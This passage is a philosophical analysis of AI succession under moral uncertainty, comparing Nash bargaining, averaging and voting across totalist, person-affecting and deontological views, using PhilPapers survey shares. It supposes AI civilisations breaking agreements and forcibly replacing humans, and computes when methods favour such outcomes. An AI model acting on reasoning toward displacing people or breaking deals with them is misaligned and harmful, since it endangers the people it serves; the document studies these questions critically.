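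Settling space gives a much bigger ratio. Greaves and Ord imagine colonies on 100,000 planets, about one in a million of the planets in our galaxy. Each colony lasts 200,000 years with a tenth of Earth's population, and the colonists live half as well as people on Earth. The present generation lowers its quality of life by 10% for a century to start the process. Totalism favours settlement 100 million times as strongly as a person-affecting view opposes it, so a credence in totalism of about one in 100 million is enough to outweigh that opposition. Greaves and Ord don't discuss AI, but the settlers in the calculation don't have to be human, and a totalist would count conscious machines on those planets in the same way.

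Under totalism, the stakes grow without limit as the possible population increases, while under the opposing theories they are limited. The person-affecting view counts the sacrifices of people alive now, who are limited in number. Most deontological objections to forced replacement are limited in the same way, because the number of victims is about eight billion whether AI minds fill one galaxy or a billion. To match totalism's stakes, a theory would need an objection to succession that grew stronger with the number of happy minds succession would produce.

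Critical-level views can meet this condition in some cases. On these views, adding a person improves the world only if her wellbeing is above some positive level α, and adding someone below it makes the world worse. Greaves and Ord show that credences in several such views act together like credence in a single one. For example, 40% credence in totalism and 10% in a view with critical level α work like 50% credence in a view whose critical level is α/5. If AI successors lived far above that level, adding them would still improve the world on the combined view. But Shulman and Bostrom's copied workers, whose wages fall to the cost of running them, might live below it. Each additional worker would then count as a loss, and their huge numbers would weigh against succession.

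This argument bears on peaceful succession more directly than on forced replacement. Greaves and Ord compare only how good outcomes are, and leave open whether a person should always bring about the best one or should do so only within limits, such as a rule against killing. Someone could therefore let totalism dominate her view of which future is best and still refuse to bring that future about by force. Their result also depends on how one compares theories. When they give each theory's scores the same spread, totalism dominates much less easily, and only on some versions of the method.

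### Is fanaticism a mistake?

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate fanaticism with a woman called Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects are not sentient. But because about 10^19 insects are alive at any one time, she devotes nearly all her time, money and energy to relieving their possible suffering. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think her behaviour is arguably inappropriate, but they don't think it is obvious that a good theory must avoid fanaticism.

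Greaves and Ord distinguish plainly sensible low-probability reasoning, such as buying insurance, from cases that seem absurd. In one such case, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use secret powers to give you any finite reward you name. If there is any chance that he is telling the truth, you can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile. They also think that a tiny credence that setting cats on fire for fun is good shouldn't govern anyone's behaviour.

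They consider their own population cases closer to insurance, for two reasons. Totalism is a serious theory, and they think an honest enquirer should probably give it at least 1% credence. Its recommendations in these cases aren't repugnant and at most override mild preferences.

On a person-affecting view, fairly little is at stake in peaceful succession, since the living lose little. Forced replacement is different. Credence in totalism may be just as reasonable there, but on the other theories the act is about the worst thing anyone could do. A person can therefore accept Greaves and Ord's reasoning about space settlement and still treat a recommendation to kill eight billion people as evidence against the method that produced it.

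The simplest solution would be to give zero credence to any theory that makes extreme claims. MacAskill and colleagues reject this as overconfident. Someone with zero credence in a theory is certain that no evidence could ever change her mind, but we can easily imagine such evidence, such as all our intellectual peers accepting the theory after long reflection.

MacAskill and colleagues discuss fanaticism mainly through a man called Doug, who could save ten lives by telling a lie. He is almost certain that he should, but he has a 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying. If the ban makes lying infinitely wrong, even a 1% credence is enough to rule out the lie. But Doug should also have some credence in a theory on which letting the ten people die is infinitely wrong. Both options then have an expected value of minus infinity, so comparing expected values can't settle which is better. They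 reply that infinite values cause the same trouble when people are unsure about facts, such as whether there is a heaven, so a solution there will probably work here too.

They also suggest changing the point at which the theories agree. We could assume that absolutists and utilitarians agree about how bad a lie is, rather than about the value of saving a life. The absolutist would then care about saving lives only to break ties. Doug should tell the lie if his credence in a version of utilitarianism scaled this way is at least 1/99 of his credence in absolutism.

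This works well for Doug, but it is alarming when applied to AI succession. If totalists and absolutists agree about how bad it is to kill someone, the absolutist can no longer block forced replacement by calling it infinitely wrong, because the killings are weighed on the same scale as the totalists' 10^58 lives. Someone who adopts this scale to avoid fanaticism about prohibitions risks letting totalism decide the matter.

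### Why bargaining ignores the multiplier

The Nash bargaining result doesn't depend on the scale of each theory's scores, so multiplying totalism's scores by M can't change which option wins. At 10% credence in totalism, this multiplies every option's product by M^0.1. With the same credences as before and each theory's worst score as the disagreement point, a divided future has a product of 0.967 and peaceful succession 0.879 before scaling. An M of 158 raises both by a factor of 1.66, to 1.60 and 1.46, and an M of 10^48 raises both by a factor of about 63,000. Forced replacement has a product of zero for any M.

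The Nash solution maximises the credence-weighted average of the logarithms of the gains. Multiplying the totalists' gains by M therefore adds the same amount to every option's average, which leaves the ranking of options unchanged. In an average of the raw scores, M multiplies the differences between the totalists' scores for the options, and if M is large enough, those differences outweigh everyone else's preferences.

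Kaczmarek and colleagues consider it a virtue of bargaining that a view doesn't gain influence just by seeing more at stake. They imagine a donor who is confident that he should give to a malaria charity but has heard evidence that another charity saves souls from hell. He has almost no faith in the religion behind it, but according to that religion a soul is astronomically more valuable than a life. Averaging could lead him to give to the soul-saving charity. Bargaining tends to lead to a choice that is tolerable under every theory.

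But ignoring the multiplier seems wrong in some cases. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a person who enjoys meat only slightly more than vegetarian food, and who is 60% sure that eating meat is fine and 40% sure that it is as bad as cannibalism. It seems obvious that she should order the vegetarian meal. If those are her only two options, Nash bargaining with the anti-utopia point gives meat a 60% chance, and it would give the same chance if the view that condemns eating meat considered it only slightly wrong.

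The advantage of ignoring stakes seems more important for AI succession. In the restaurant, we can compare the stakes well enough to use them, since a slight preference for steak clearly matters less than cannibalism. For succession, reasonable ways of comparing the theories give values of M from 1 to 10^48, and the choice among them decides whether the living survive. It is sensible to ignore a number that nobody can estimate, but then deontologists also can't argue that their view should count for more because mass killing is so wrong.

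### Two decisions in one bargain

Stakes can still influence a bargain when it covers several decisions at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Jenny, who has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. The donation matters more under total utilitarianism, and the killing matters more under common-sense morality.

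The same structure fits AI succession. Suppose a person has 50% credence in totalism and 50% in deontology. They must decide whether AI systems may displace people on Earth without their consent, and whether AI minds inherit the resources of distant star systems. The totalists gain a little from displacement, which frees some land for computing, and a great deal from AI minds inheriting the distant resources. The deontologists strongly oppose displacement and would slightly prefer that humanity kept the distant resources.

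If the person takes the choices one at a time, each has only two options, so the Nash bargaining solution with the anti-utopia point is a fair coin flip for each. This gives a 50% chance that people lose their homes without consent, and a 25% chance of an outcome that is bad according to both theories, in which people lose their homes and AI minds inherit nothing.

If she takes the choices together, she has four combinations to choose from. The scores come from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt. Each theory's gains are measured from its lowest score, −10. With equal credences, leaving out the exponents doesn't change the ranking.

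| Combination | Totalism | Deontology | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement allowed, AI minds inherit | 10 | −10 | 20 × 0 = 0 |
| Consent required, AI minds inherit | 9 | 9 | 19 × 19 = 361 |
| Displacement allowed, AI minds inherit nothing | −9 | −9 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Consent required, AI minds inherit nothing | −10 | 10 | 0 × 20 = 0 |

The bargain requires consent and lets AI minds inherit. Each theory gets its way on the matter it cares about most and gives way on the other. The bargain gives each theory a score of 9, compared with an average of 0 from the two coin flips. It remains the best choice, with no lottery mixed in, as long as credence in totalism is between 5% and 95%.

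The compromise works because totalists, by their own theory, value the inheritance 19 times as much as displacement. It also requires the two sides to value different things most. If both sides valued displacement at 19 and the inheritance at 1, neither could offer the other a worthwhile trade, and the best bargain would again leave displacement to a coin flip.

Each of the four succession options bundles two issues, how AI minds take over and what they get. This is partly why the parliament did much better with all four options than when it had to choose between forced replacement and no succession.

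### Which decisions belong together?

Nash bargaining gives Jenny different recommendations depending on whether she considers her choices together or separately, even though the choices are the same. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. The fundamental description of a decision includes everything a person will ever choose, but nobody can reason that way in practice. A usable method should therefore give roughly the same answer for many smaller descriptions, and Nash bargaining doesn't.

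Averaging does better, provided we fix the unit once for all decisions. With the table's scores as that unit, deontology loses 19 from displacement and totalism gains 1, so consent wins when we consider that choice alone. The inheritance wins by the same margin, and combining the choices makes no difference. If we instead rescaled each theory's scores to run from 0 to 1 separately for every choice, the theories would tie on both, and we would have to toss coins again.

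Kaczmarek and colleagues think a rule they call decisionism can rescue bargaining. Under this rule, a person's options are the plans she can decide on now. No one can settle a complete plan for the rest of her life, but Jenny can easily settle both of her choices at once. Under decisionism, she should therefore use the table with four combinations, which they think gives the right result. In the succession case, the answer would depend on the decision-maker's power to commit. A government that could guarantee AI minds a share of distant resources would have to require consent, while an official who controlled only land on Earth would face the coin flip.

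A larger bundle can also give a worse answer. Suppose the bundle also includes the choice of whether AI systems may kill people who get in their way. The totalists gain 1 from allowing it and the deontologists lose 400, which is about 21 times what they lose from displacement. Both sides do best with a bargain that forbids the killing and lets AI minds inherit. If the bargain also requires consent for displacement, the totalists gain 19 and the deontologists 419, and the product is 7,961. If it allows displacement without consent, they gain 20 and 400, and the product is 8,000. The larger product is chosen, so adding the choice about killing leads to a bargain that allows displacement without consent.

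So the deontologists win the decision about killing, but adding it makes them lose the decision about consent. Displacement reduces their gain, which is now very large, by less than 5%, and it is worth more than 5% to the totalists. Decisionism doesn't help, because anyone who can decide about displacement and inheritance together can decide about killing as well. The result is the same with the random-dictator point.

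Averaging would still require consent in this case, however many decisions we grouped together, because a loss of 19 outweighs a gain of 1. But this holds only if totalism's multiplier is below 19.

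## Can the future be divided so that every view gets most of what it wants?

A divided future has come out ahead in most of the calculations so far, but they all assume that somebody could bring one about. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, treats partial moral agreement combined with trade or compromise as the most likely route to a mostly great future. Whether humans and AI minds could make such a trade depends on what each side wants and on who would enforce the terms.

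### Near space and far space

The simplest trade would divide the future by distance, so that each side gives up what it cares about least. People with ordinary values, who want their families to be safe and their communities to last, would get the space near Earth. People with expansive values, who want as much flourishing as physics allows, would get everything farther away.

One version of the trade puts the border a billion light years from Earth. Because the universe is expanding, nothing that leaves Earth today can ever get farther than roughly 16 billion light years, so the human region would be about 0.02% of the reachable space. Shulman and Bostrom guess that 0.01% would be about 90% as good for humans as having everything. The totalists would get the other 99.98% of the resources. Their score of 0.90 for a divided future was based on humans keeping a tenth.

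An obvious objection is that a billion light years is an arbitrary round number. Nash bargaining can replace it with a calculated one. Let s be the share of resources that humans keep. The totalists value their part in proportion to its size, so they get 1 − s. For the other two delegations, we need a curve that rises quickly and then flattens, and s / (s + 0.0000111) gives 0.9 at a share of 0.01%, as Shulman and Bostrom suggest. If totalism has credence p, the bargain picks the s that maximises:

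p × log(1 − s) + (1 − p) × log(s / (s + 0.0000111))

| Credence in totalism | Human share | Distance to the border (light years) | Value to the human side | Value to the totalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11% | 1.7 billion | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 40% | 0.41% | 2.6 billion | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 0.99% | 3.4 billion | 99.9% | 99.0% |

The border moves surprisingly little as the credences change, and each side always gets at least 99% of what it wants. The curve is crude because it gives the Milky Way on its own almost no value, although most people would surely be content with a whole galaxy. If so, the border could be much closer to Earth and both sides would do even better.

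### Who takes the risk?

A person with ordinary values could accept these calculations and still refuse the trade. People would have to build AI minds here before sending them to distant galaxies. That would risk everything she cares about, and the main gain would be galaxies she never wanted.

Suppose that trying to divide the future carries some risk of forced replacement, while no succession carries none. In the earlier scores, the person-affecting delegates rate a divided future at 1 and no succession at 0.80, so they would accept up to a 20% risk of forced replacement. The deontologists already prefer no succession and would accept no risk. In a vote between the two options, the person-affecting delegates decide the result, and the parliament chooses no succession once the risk passes 20%.

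The best reply is that the totalists would lose very little by waiting. The earlier estimate, that a century's delay would lose them only one part in 10^13, counted just the lives that the Milky Way could have held in that time. They lose more because the expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach, but that loss is still only about one part in 50 million of the reachable space per century. They should therefore agree to a pause of several centuries if it made the handover even slightly safer. This reply is strong if the opportunity stays open. But a totalist might worry that a cautious humanity would never hand over to AI, or would destroy itself first, and then the loss from waiting would look much larger.

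### Losses that resources can't repair

Some disagreements remain however much space there is. One person wants to protect Earth's wild ecosystems, and another thinks they contain so much animal suffering that we should end them. Neither would accept any number of galaxies as compensation for losing. Similarly, someone who objects to factory farms would still object to them if vegans settled a distant planet.

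Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* distinguishes between conflicts caused by scarcity and conflicts over what a particular person does. A surgeon torn between utilitarianism and deontology might consider killing one patient for organs that would save five, but if organs were unlimited, killing the patient would be wrong under both theories. More resources don't help if you want to keep a secret that I want to tell, because I either tell it or I don't. A market could still settle the matter if you paid me to keep quiet, but only if there is an amount I would accept.

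Most of the conflict between totalists and deontologists over succession seems to come from scarcity. Totalists want land and energy for AI minds, and deontologists object to taking them from people. Space eases the conflict by providing more of both, but never completely, since a totalist can always use more. The people who want to abolish wild nature mostly care about scale too, so they might agree to leave Earth's forests alone in exchange for influence over a billion other worlds. But this is a guess about what people value, and a few who refuse any deal could make part of the trade impossible.

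### Shares instead of votes

So far, the delegates have voted or bargained over one decision. Another approach gives each theory its own resources. In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) imagines dividing yourself into sub-agents, each certain of one moral theory. Each sub-agent gets a share of your money and time in proportion to your credence in its theory and spends it as it likes, unless the sub-agents agree on something better.

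Plant imagines a donor with 60% credence in totalism and 40% in a person-affecting view. The totalist sub-agent wants to prevent human extinction, and the person-affecting one wants to help the global poor. Neither has anything to offer the other, so the donor splits the money 60/40. Averaging would send all of it to preventing extinction, even at 1% credence in totalism. Plant later developed the idea with Kaczmarek and Lloyd, and they note that some people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, already seem to give billions of dollars in roughly this way.

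Dividing the future literally by credence looks odd. Under the 40/20/40 credences, the totalists would get 40% of all reachable space, and so 40% of the AI civilisation they hoped for. The person-affecting delegates would get 20% for eight billion people, vastly more than those people could use. The deontologists would get 40% for a duty that perhaps a single galaxy would satisfy.

If all space were alike, the totalists could not trade for the other delegations' surplus, because they would have only more space to offer. The deontologists would keep billions of galaxies they hardly care about, and the totalists would stay at 40%.

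The outcome is worse if the theories' shares are spent against each other. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor called Jane who is torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to create people. Half of her money pays for fertility treatment and half for contraception, and the two cancel out. Giving everything to a malaria charity would be better by both theories. If each theory assigns 10 to its favourite charity, −10 to the opposing one and 3 to the malaria charity, then on either theory splitting the money is worth 0 and giving it all to the malaria charity is worth 3. The same problem would arise if totalists spent their share building AI successors while deontologists spent theirs on preventing them.

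Delegates who value near and far space differently can trade one for the other. Suppose each side divides 100 points between owning all of near space and owning all of far space. The person-affecting delegates and the deontologists, acting together, give 90 points to near space and 10 to far space, while the totalists give 1 to near space and 99 to far space. If each side keeps its proportional share of both, the totalists own 40% of Earth, which is what the other side fears.

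| | Proportional shares, no trade | Humans get near space, AI minds get far space |
|---|---|---|
| Person-affecting delegates and deontologists (60%) | 60 | 90 |
| Totalists (40%) | 40 | 99 |

Both sides gain a lot, and no other deal has a higher Nash product. For instance, if 1% of far space moved to the human side, that side would gain 0.1 points and the totalists would lose about 1.

Lloyd, working alone, used a different rule because he wanted to include theories that rank options but don't average over risks, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's bargaining model excludes. He lists every deal that both sides prefer to no trade and that can't be improved for one side without hurting the other. For each deal, he measures a side's satisfaction as the fraction of the listed deals that it likes no better than that one. He then chooses the deal that makes the less satisfied side as satisfied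 as possible.

In the succession case, nearly all the deals on the list give humans near space plus between 0 and 60% of far space. Lloyd's rule picks the middle of that range, so humans get about 30% of far space. Compared with the Nash deal, the totalists lose nearly 30 points and the human side gains 3. Lloyd calls his rule only one promising option, and this result suggests why someone might want another. The rule can give an absolutist a seat because it ignores how strongly each side prefers one deal to another, but the trade was attractive because the human side cared so little about far space.

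Lloyd's contracts are more useful here. In one example, a person can buy certain goods today and others later. One theory gives most weight to today's purchases and the other to the later ones. Without a deal, each theory scores 750. Under a contract that has each theory govern the purchases it gives most weight, each scores 1,100. Lloyd also allows contracts that depend on what happens later. The delegates could agree, for example, that AI minds will inherit the distant galaxies only if people find good evidence that those minds are conscious. The totalists should like that condition too, since they see no value in a universe full of unconscious machines.

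These models all describe one person's decisions. Someone with 40% credence in totalism can divide only her own money, time and political support, because her credence doesn't give her ownership of 40% of the galaxies.

### When both sides want everything

The trade depends on the human side wanting only a limited amount of space. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* gives a reason to doubt this. After superintelligence, many groups might have already satisfied all the wishes that take limited resources. Their remaining wishes could be ones for which twice the resources are twice as good, and trades that benefit both sides are much rarer between groups with such wishes.

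If the human side values every additional galaxy as much as the last, the Nash formula gives humans 60% of the future and AI minds 40%, matching the credences. Each side then gets only that share of what it wants, whereas both got more than 99% under the flattening curve.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a solution. Suppose a million people with equal resources each want simulations of themselves and also value happy, flourishing people in general, but only a thousandth as much. Acting alone, each would spend everything on simulations. If they all agreed to spend on flourishing people instead, each would get a million times as much of something she values a thousandth as much, making her a thousand times better off by her own standards.

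The gain is so large because so many people take part, whereas a parliament has only three delegations. The totalists already control 40% of the future, so they would pool resources with the others only if they valued the shared good more than 40% as much per galaxy as their favourite use of the space. Worlds where humans and AI minds live well together might pass that test for the deontologists, but would pass it for the totalists only if humans didn't use up most of the resources.

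### An AI civilisation that can't be held to the deal

Lloyd stipulates that the delegates in his model believe contracts about the future will be "rigorously enforced". No one can assume such enforcement against an AI civilisation that controls nearly all the matter within reach, because it could probably take the human region too if it wanted to.

To work out how Nash bargaining responds, suppose that having no succession is safe, while a divided future and peaceful succession carry the same chance that the AI minds break their promise. Suppose also that a broken promise leads to forced replacement. We use the same credences and scores as throughout, with each theory's worst score as the disagreement point.

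| Chance that the AI minds break the deal | Chance that the bargain tries a divided future | Overall chance of forced replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 10% |
| 42% | 100% | 42% |
| 50% | 83% | 42% |
| 70% | 58% | 41% |
| 100% | 40% | 40% |

The bargain always chooses a divided future until the risk that the AI minds will cheat reaches about 42%. Above that, it chooses a divided future less often as the risk rises, and the chance of forced replacement stays at about 40%. If the AI minds are certain to cheat, a divided future amounts to forced replacement, and the result is the same 40% gamble that Nash bargaining gave when forced replacement and no succession were the only options. Well before cheating is certain, the method accepts risks that most people would find appalling. The deontologists can't prevent this, because the totalists score no succession at zero.

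The risk also adds up over time. To keep the total chance of a breach below 20% for a million years, the chance in any one year would have to be under about one in 4.5 million. Distance helps a little, because AI minds a billion light years away would need at least a billion years to come back. The most dangerous period is therefore probably the first few centuries, when both sides still live in the same solar system.

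Real power also affects how the future would be divided. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* cites the political scientist James Fearon's observation that two states with perfect information should always prefer a negotiated settlement to a war, and that the settlement should roughly match each side's chance of winning. Humans' share would then depend on their chance of winning a war, whatever anyone's credences were. On the curve used above, even a one-in-1,000 chance would get humans a region worth 99% of what they want. But that chance would shrink as the AI civilisation grew, and at one in a million the region would be worth only about 8%.

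A change in moral views could also end the deal. Lloyd argues that a person's past credences should not bind her, so if she loses confidence in a theory, the contracts that favour it should weaken. This is sensible for one person deciding where to give her money. In a divided future, though, it would let either civilisation decide after a thousand years that the other's claim rested on an outdated philosophy, and the humans could be evicted as a result.

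A strong party might be able to extort others without breaking the deal. Forethought warns that some groups could commit to doing things others find terrible unless those others hand over resources. If they carried out enough of these threats, the future could be worse than nothing.

### A view that objects to the other region

The trade also fails if one side can't tolerate the other region existing. The deontologists' score of 0.95 for a divided future assumes that distant AI minds hardly bother them. But some people might think that making such minds is wrong anywhere, perhaps because no mind can consent to its own design, or because handing over any part of the future betrays our descendants.

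If these deontologists think a divided future and peaceful succession are both as bad as forced replacement, they score no succession at 1 and everything else at 0. Nash bargaining with the anti-utopia point then recommends a lottery with about a 51% chance of peaceful succession and a 49% chance of no succession. The lottery excludes the divided future because the deontologists give no credit for saving humanity's region, and the totalists prefer peaceful succession, which gives AI a larger inheritance.

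Milder objections don't have this effect. The deontologists can lower their score for a divided future from 0.95 to about 0.48 and the bargain will still recommend it with probability 1, as long as they think peaceful succession is at least slightly worse. Even if they dislike the AI region a good deal, they can still prefer a divided future to a coin toss.

Whether a division can satisfy a view depends on whether its objection grows with the size of the region it objects to. A totalist who thinks humans would waste the space near Earth loses only 0.02% of the resources if the border is a billion light years away, so she can easily accept it. Someone who is horrified by even one AI mind has no reason to be 4,000 times less horrified by an AI region 4,000 times smaller. She would need there to be no AI region, and the totalists can't agree to that without giving up nearly everything they want.

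### One choice about who holds power

Dividing space may not divide control over it. If a single AI system or government ended up commanding the armies, factories and launch sites, the choice of who controls that system or government would settle everything else, including whether to respect the agreed borders.

When a person has several indivisible units to assign, Lloyd would hold a separate lottery for each, with each theory's chance of winning equal to its credence. If totalism has 40% credence and there are 100 star systems, the totalists would usually win between 30 and 50. With a million systems, they would win almost exactly 40%, and with only one, they would win everything or nothing. So the future becomes harder to divide as fewer decisions settle it. If one decision settles it and the choice is between forced replacement and no succession, the result is again either the 40% gamble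 of Nash bargaining or the sudden switch at 50% under voting.

Splitting control in half might be even worse. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a flooding mine with 10 giraffes trapped in one shaft and 20 canaries in another. You are equally torn between a theory that gives every animal the same moral status and one that counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. Blocking one shaft saves the animals in it and drowns the others. Dividing the bricks between the shafts, as a proportional split would suggest, washes debris into both and kills all the animals. Leaving both shafts alone saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries, and in their model the theories agree to do that because both prefer it to tossing a coin over which shaft to block. Giving two hostile systems half of the world's weapons each could be similarly disastrous for both sides. Both sides could prefer leaving power spread among many people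 and institutions to a lottery for total control, even if it is nobody's first choice.

Plant offers another reason to avoid a single decisive choice. He admits that a theory with more credence could overpower a weaker one, but he expects this to be rare because the stronger theory will need the weaker one's cooperation later, just as people behave better when they know they will meet again. A permanent transfer of power removes that reason for restraint, since the losing side would have no future cooperation to withhold.

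Totalists therefore have good reason to oppose building such a system, even though they have the most to gain from AI successors. They could permanently lose the distant galaxies if supporters of a rival view controlled it, and if nobody controlled it, the galaxies might go to minds that felt nothing.

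## How do surveys of philosophers change the result?

So far we have picked the credences to show how each method works, and a reader who dislikes a result can pick others. One way to find less arbitrary numbers is to look at what philosophers believe.

David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed philosophers in 2009 and 2020. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) describes the second PhilPapers Survey, for which they invited 7,685 philosophers. Most were regular faculty in six English-speaking countries, and the rest were philosophers elsewhere who publish in English. Of those invited, 1,785 (23%) completed the survey, each answering 40 main questions and at least ten of a further 60.

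### The answers on ethics

One of the main questions was "Normative ethics: deontology, consequentialism, or virtue ethics?" Consequentialists judge acts by their results, while virtue ethicists start from what a person of good character would do. Respondents could accept a view, lean toward it, judge each view separately, or write in their own answer.

| Answer | Accept or lean toward it | Accept or lean toward it and no other |
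|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 32.1% | 19.7% |
| Consequentialism | 30.6% | 21.4% |
| Virtue ethics | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| Other | 18.2% | 33.8% |

The first column adds up to more than 100% because about 15% of respondents endorsed a combination. The second column comes from the survey's website, PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, and includes those people under "other", along with undecided respondents and those who wrote in an answer. The most common write-ins were pluralism (31 people) and particularism (23), the view that morality doesn't rest on general principles.

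The survey had no question on population ethics, the field that studies whether adding people makes the world better. The planning document, *PhilPapers Survey 2020* (2020), lists the non-identity problem among the questions its organisers considered and dropped. Shiller's climate argument rests on this problem, since a policy that changes who will exist leaves nobody worse off. The organisers also dropped a more detailed version of the ethics question that would have separated three kinds of consequentialist. Neither totalism nor the person-affecting view was on their list, so the survey doesn't report how many philosophers hold either view.

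### Why the shares are not seats

Consequentialists think results determine what we should do, but they can disagree about which results are best. Some are totalists, while others hold a person-affecting view and belong with that delegation. Someone who wants the highest average wellbeing isn't a totalist either, but might vote like one here because very happy successors would raise the average.

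Not all consequentialists accept killing for the greater good, either. Bourget and Chalmers also asked about the footbridge case, in which pushing a man to his death would save five people from a trolley. Only 382 respondents accepted or leaned toward pushing him, while 532 accepted or leaned toward consequentialism, so at least 150 of those 532 did not accept or lean toward pushing. Forced replacement resembles the footbridge case with eight billion victims, so a parliament that counts every consequentialist as a totalist probably overstates support for forced replacement.

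Deontologists raise the opposite problem. A deontologist can think that the best future contains the most wellbeing but that we may not kill anyone to reach it. She would reject forced replacement but welcome peaceful succession, and none of our three delegations represents her.

To seat people correctly, we would need to know each person's answers to both questions, not just the totals for each question. Suppose 49% of philosophers were consequentialists and 40% held the total view. The share who held both could be anything from 0% to 40%. It would be about 20% if the two views were unrelated, but they are probably related.

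Virtue ethics has no seat, although it was the most popular answer. A person of good character would surely not kill eight billion people, but her view of peaceful succession is less clear. She might see it as a generous act that makes way for happier minds, or as a betrayal of what earlier generations handed down.

### What other people think about creating lives

Psychologists have asked the public some questions that the surveys of philosophers left out. In *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola et al., 2022), participants judged it good to create a new happy person and about equally bad to create a new unhappy one. This is evidence against including many strict person-affecting delegates in a moral parliament.

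It isn't clear that these participants were totalists. A commenter in an online discussion, *the psychology of population ethics*, pointed out that they gave suffering extra weight yet thought it good to create lives of neutral wellbeing, and that they sometimes approved of adding unhappy people to a world if this raised average wellbeing. The commenter was reluctant to have philosophers adopt the public's views just because many people hold them.

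*Is the non-identity problem relevant to public health and policy?* reports another survey, which asked directly about the non-identity problem. The paper distinguishes three views using a choice between conserving and depleting resources, where the policy affects who will be born. On the person-affecting principle, we should choose depletion, because it makes people now alive much better off and harms nobody later. On the no-difference view, we should conserve, just as we would if the same people would exist either way. An intermediate view gives existing people priority but favors conservation if the later losses are large enough.

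In the same survey, 135 free-text comments mentioned the problem. It made no difference to the person's answer in 116 of them (86%) and was decisive in 14 (10%). These are only the people who brought the problem up, so the 10% is a weak basis for a credence. The no-difference view also doesn't imply totalism, since someone can think it matters how well off future people are, whoever they turn out to be, without thinking that more people would be better.

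If we took the public's answers at face value and gave all the person-affecting seats to the totalists, the earlier 40/20/40 parliament would become 60/0/40. The Nash bargaining solution would still be a divided future.

### Three parliaments

The survey doesn't determine how to assign the seats, so we can try three assignments and see what changes. All three use the "accept or lean toward" column, rescaled so that the seats add up to 100%.

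In the first parliament, every consequentialist is a totalist and virtue ethicists have no seats. In the second, half of the consequentialists are totalists and the other half join the person-affecting delegates. This even split is an assumption, because nobody has published the real figure for philosophers. In the third parliament, every consequentialist is a totalist and the virtue ethicists join the deontologists.

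| Parliament | Totalists | Person-affecting | Deontologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every consequentialist is a totalist | 48.8% | 0% | 51.2% |
| Half of consequentialists are totalists | 24.4% | 24.4% | 51.2% |
| Virtue ethicists join the deontologists | 30.7% | 0% | 69.3% |

When the choice is between forced replacement and no succession, Nash bargaining from the anti-utopia point again gives forced replacement a chance equal to the totalists' share. That chance varies widely across these parliaments (49%, 24% and 31%), but it is appallingly high in all of them.

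Under voting, the "no succession" option wins in all three, but only by 51.2% to 48.8% when every consequentialist is a totalist. That margin depends on which respondents we count. If we include only people who chose a single theory, consequentialism leads deontology by 373 to 343, the totalists have 52.1% of the seats, and the parliament votes for forced replacement. If we also limit the count to the leading departments that Bourget and Chalmers used for comparison with 2009, the totalists have 48.6% and forced replacement loses. We shouldn't decide a question like this with a method whose result can depend on which of two columns in a table we use.

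With all four options, the results are much steadier. These are the Nash products from the score table used throughout:

| Parliament | Peaceful succession | Divided future |
|---|---|---|
| Every consequentialist is a totalist | 0.870 | 0.925 |
| Half of consequentialists are totalists | 0.870 | 0.949 |
| Virtue ethicists join the deontologists | 0.843 | 0.934 |

A divided future wins in all three, and no lottery does better. Voting after negotiation also leads to a divided future, except again in the parliament with 52.1% totalists, who could outvote the deontologists and choose peaceful succession.

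Averaging the scores also favours a divided future if every theory has the same scale. Forced replacement wins if totalism's scores are multiplied by more than about 17, 53 or 36, in the order of the table. Reasonable ways of comparing the theories gave multipliers from 1 to 10^48, so for anyone who averages, the choice of scale matters far more than the survey shares.

### How many totalists would it take?

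We can also ask how far the totalists' share would have to rise before Nash bargaining abandoned the divided future. Suppose the rest of the credence is split equally between the other two delegations. Replacing a divided future with peaceful succession raises the totalists' score by about 5.6%, from 0.90 to 0.95. It lowers the person-affecting delegates' score by 5% and the deontologists' by 15.8%. If p is the credence in totalism, a small shift toward peaceful succession is worth making when:

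p × 5.6 > (1 − p)/2 × (5 + 15.8)

The two sides are equal when p, the credence in totalism, is about 65%. Below that, the divided future wins outright. Peaceful succession wins outright from about 70%, which we find by repeating the calculation with peaceful succession as the starting point and asking whether to shift back. Between these thresholds, the bargain is a lottery. At 67%, for example, it gives peaceful succession a 43% chance and a divided future a 57% chance.

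These thresholds depend on who holds the remaining seats.

| Who holds the remaining seats | Divided future wins up to | Peaceful succession wins from |
|---|---|---|
| All deontologists | 74% | 78% |
| Half deontologists, half person-affecting | 65% | 70% |
| All person-affecting | 47% | 50% |

No survey parliament has a totalist share above 52.1%, so none reaches the 65% threshold. To reach it, consequentialists would have to outnumber deontologists by almost two to one. But the missing data on person-affecting views could matter. The last row shows that if nearly all the non-totalists held such a view, a totalist share of about half would be enough to end the divided future's lead.

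A parliament can also have too few totalists for the bargain to divide the future. If totalism has less than 5% credence and deontology has the rest, the bargain leaves some chance of no succession.

### The kind of deontologist matters more than the number

If the deontologists dropped their duty to keep humanity going and objected only to harming living people, peaceful succession would win in all three parliaments, though only barely when just half of the consequentialists are totalists. The survey doesn't separate deontologists who accept this duty from those who don't, so knowing how many philosophers are deontologists isn't enough to determine which future would win.

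Deontologists who hold the total view about outcomes would have a similar effect. Suppose they score forced replacement at 0, no succession at 0.5, a divided future at 0.95 and peaceful succession at 1. In the parliament where every consequentialist is a totalist, the bargain starts to include some chance of peaceful succession once about half of the deontologists score the outcomes this way. It recommends peaceful succession outright once about 58% of them do.

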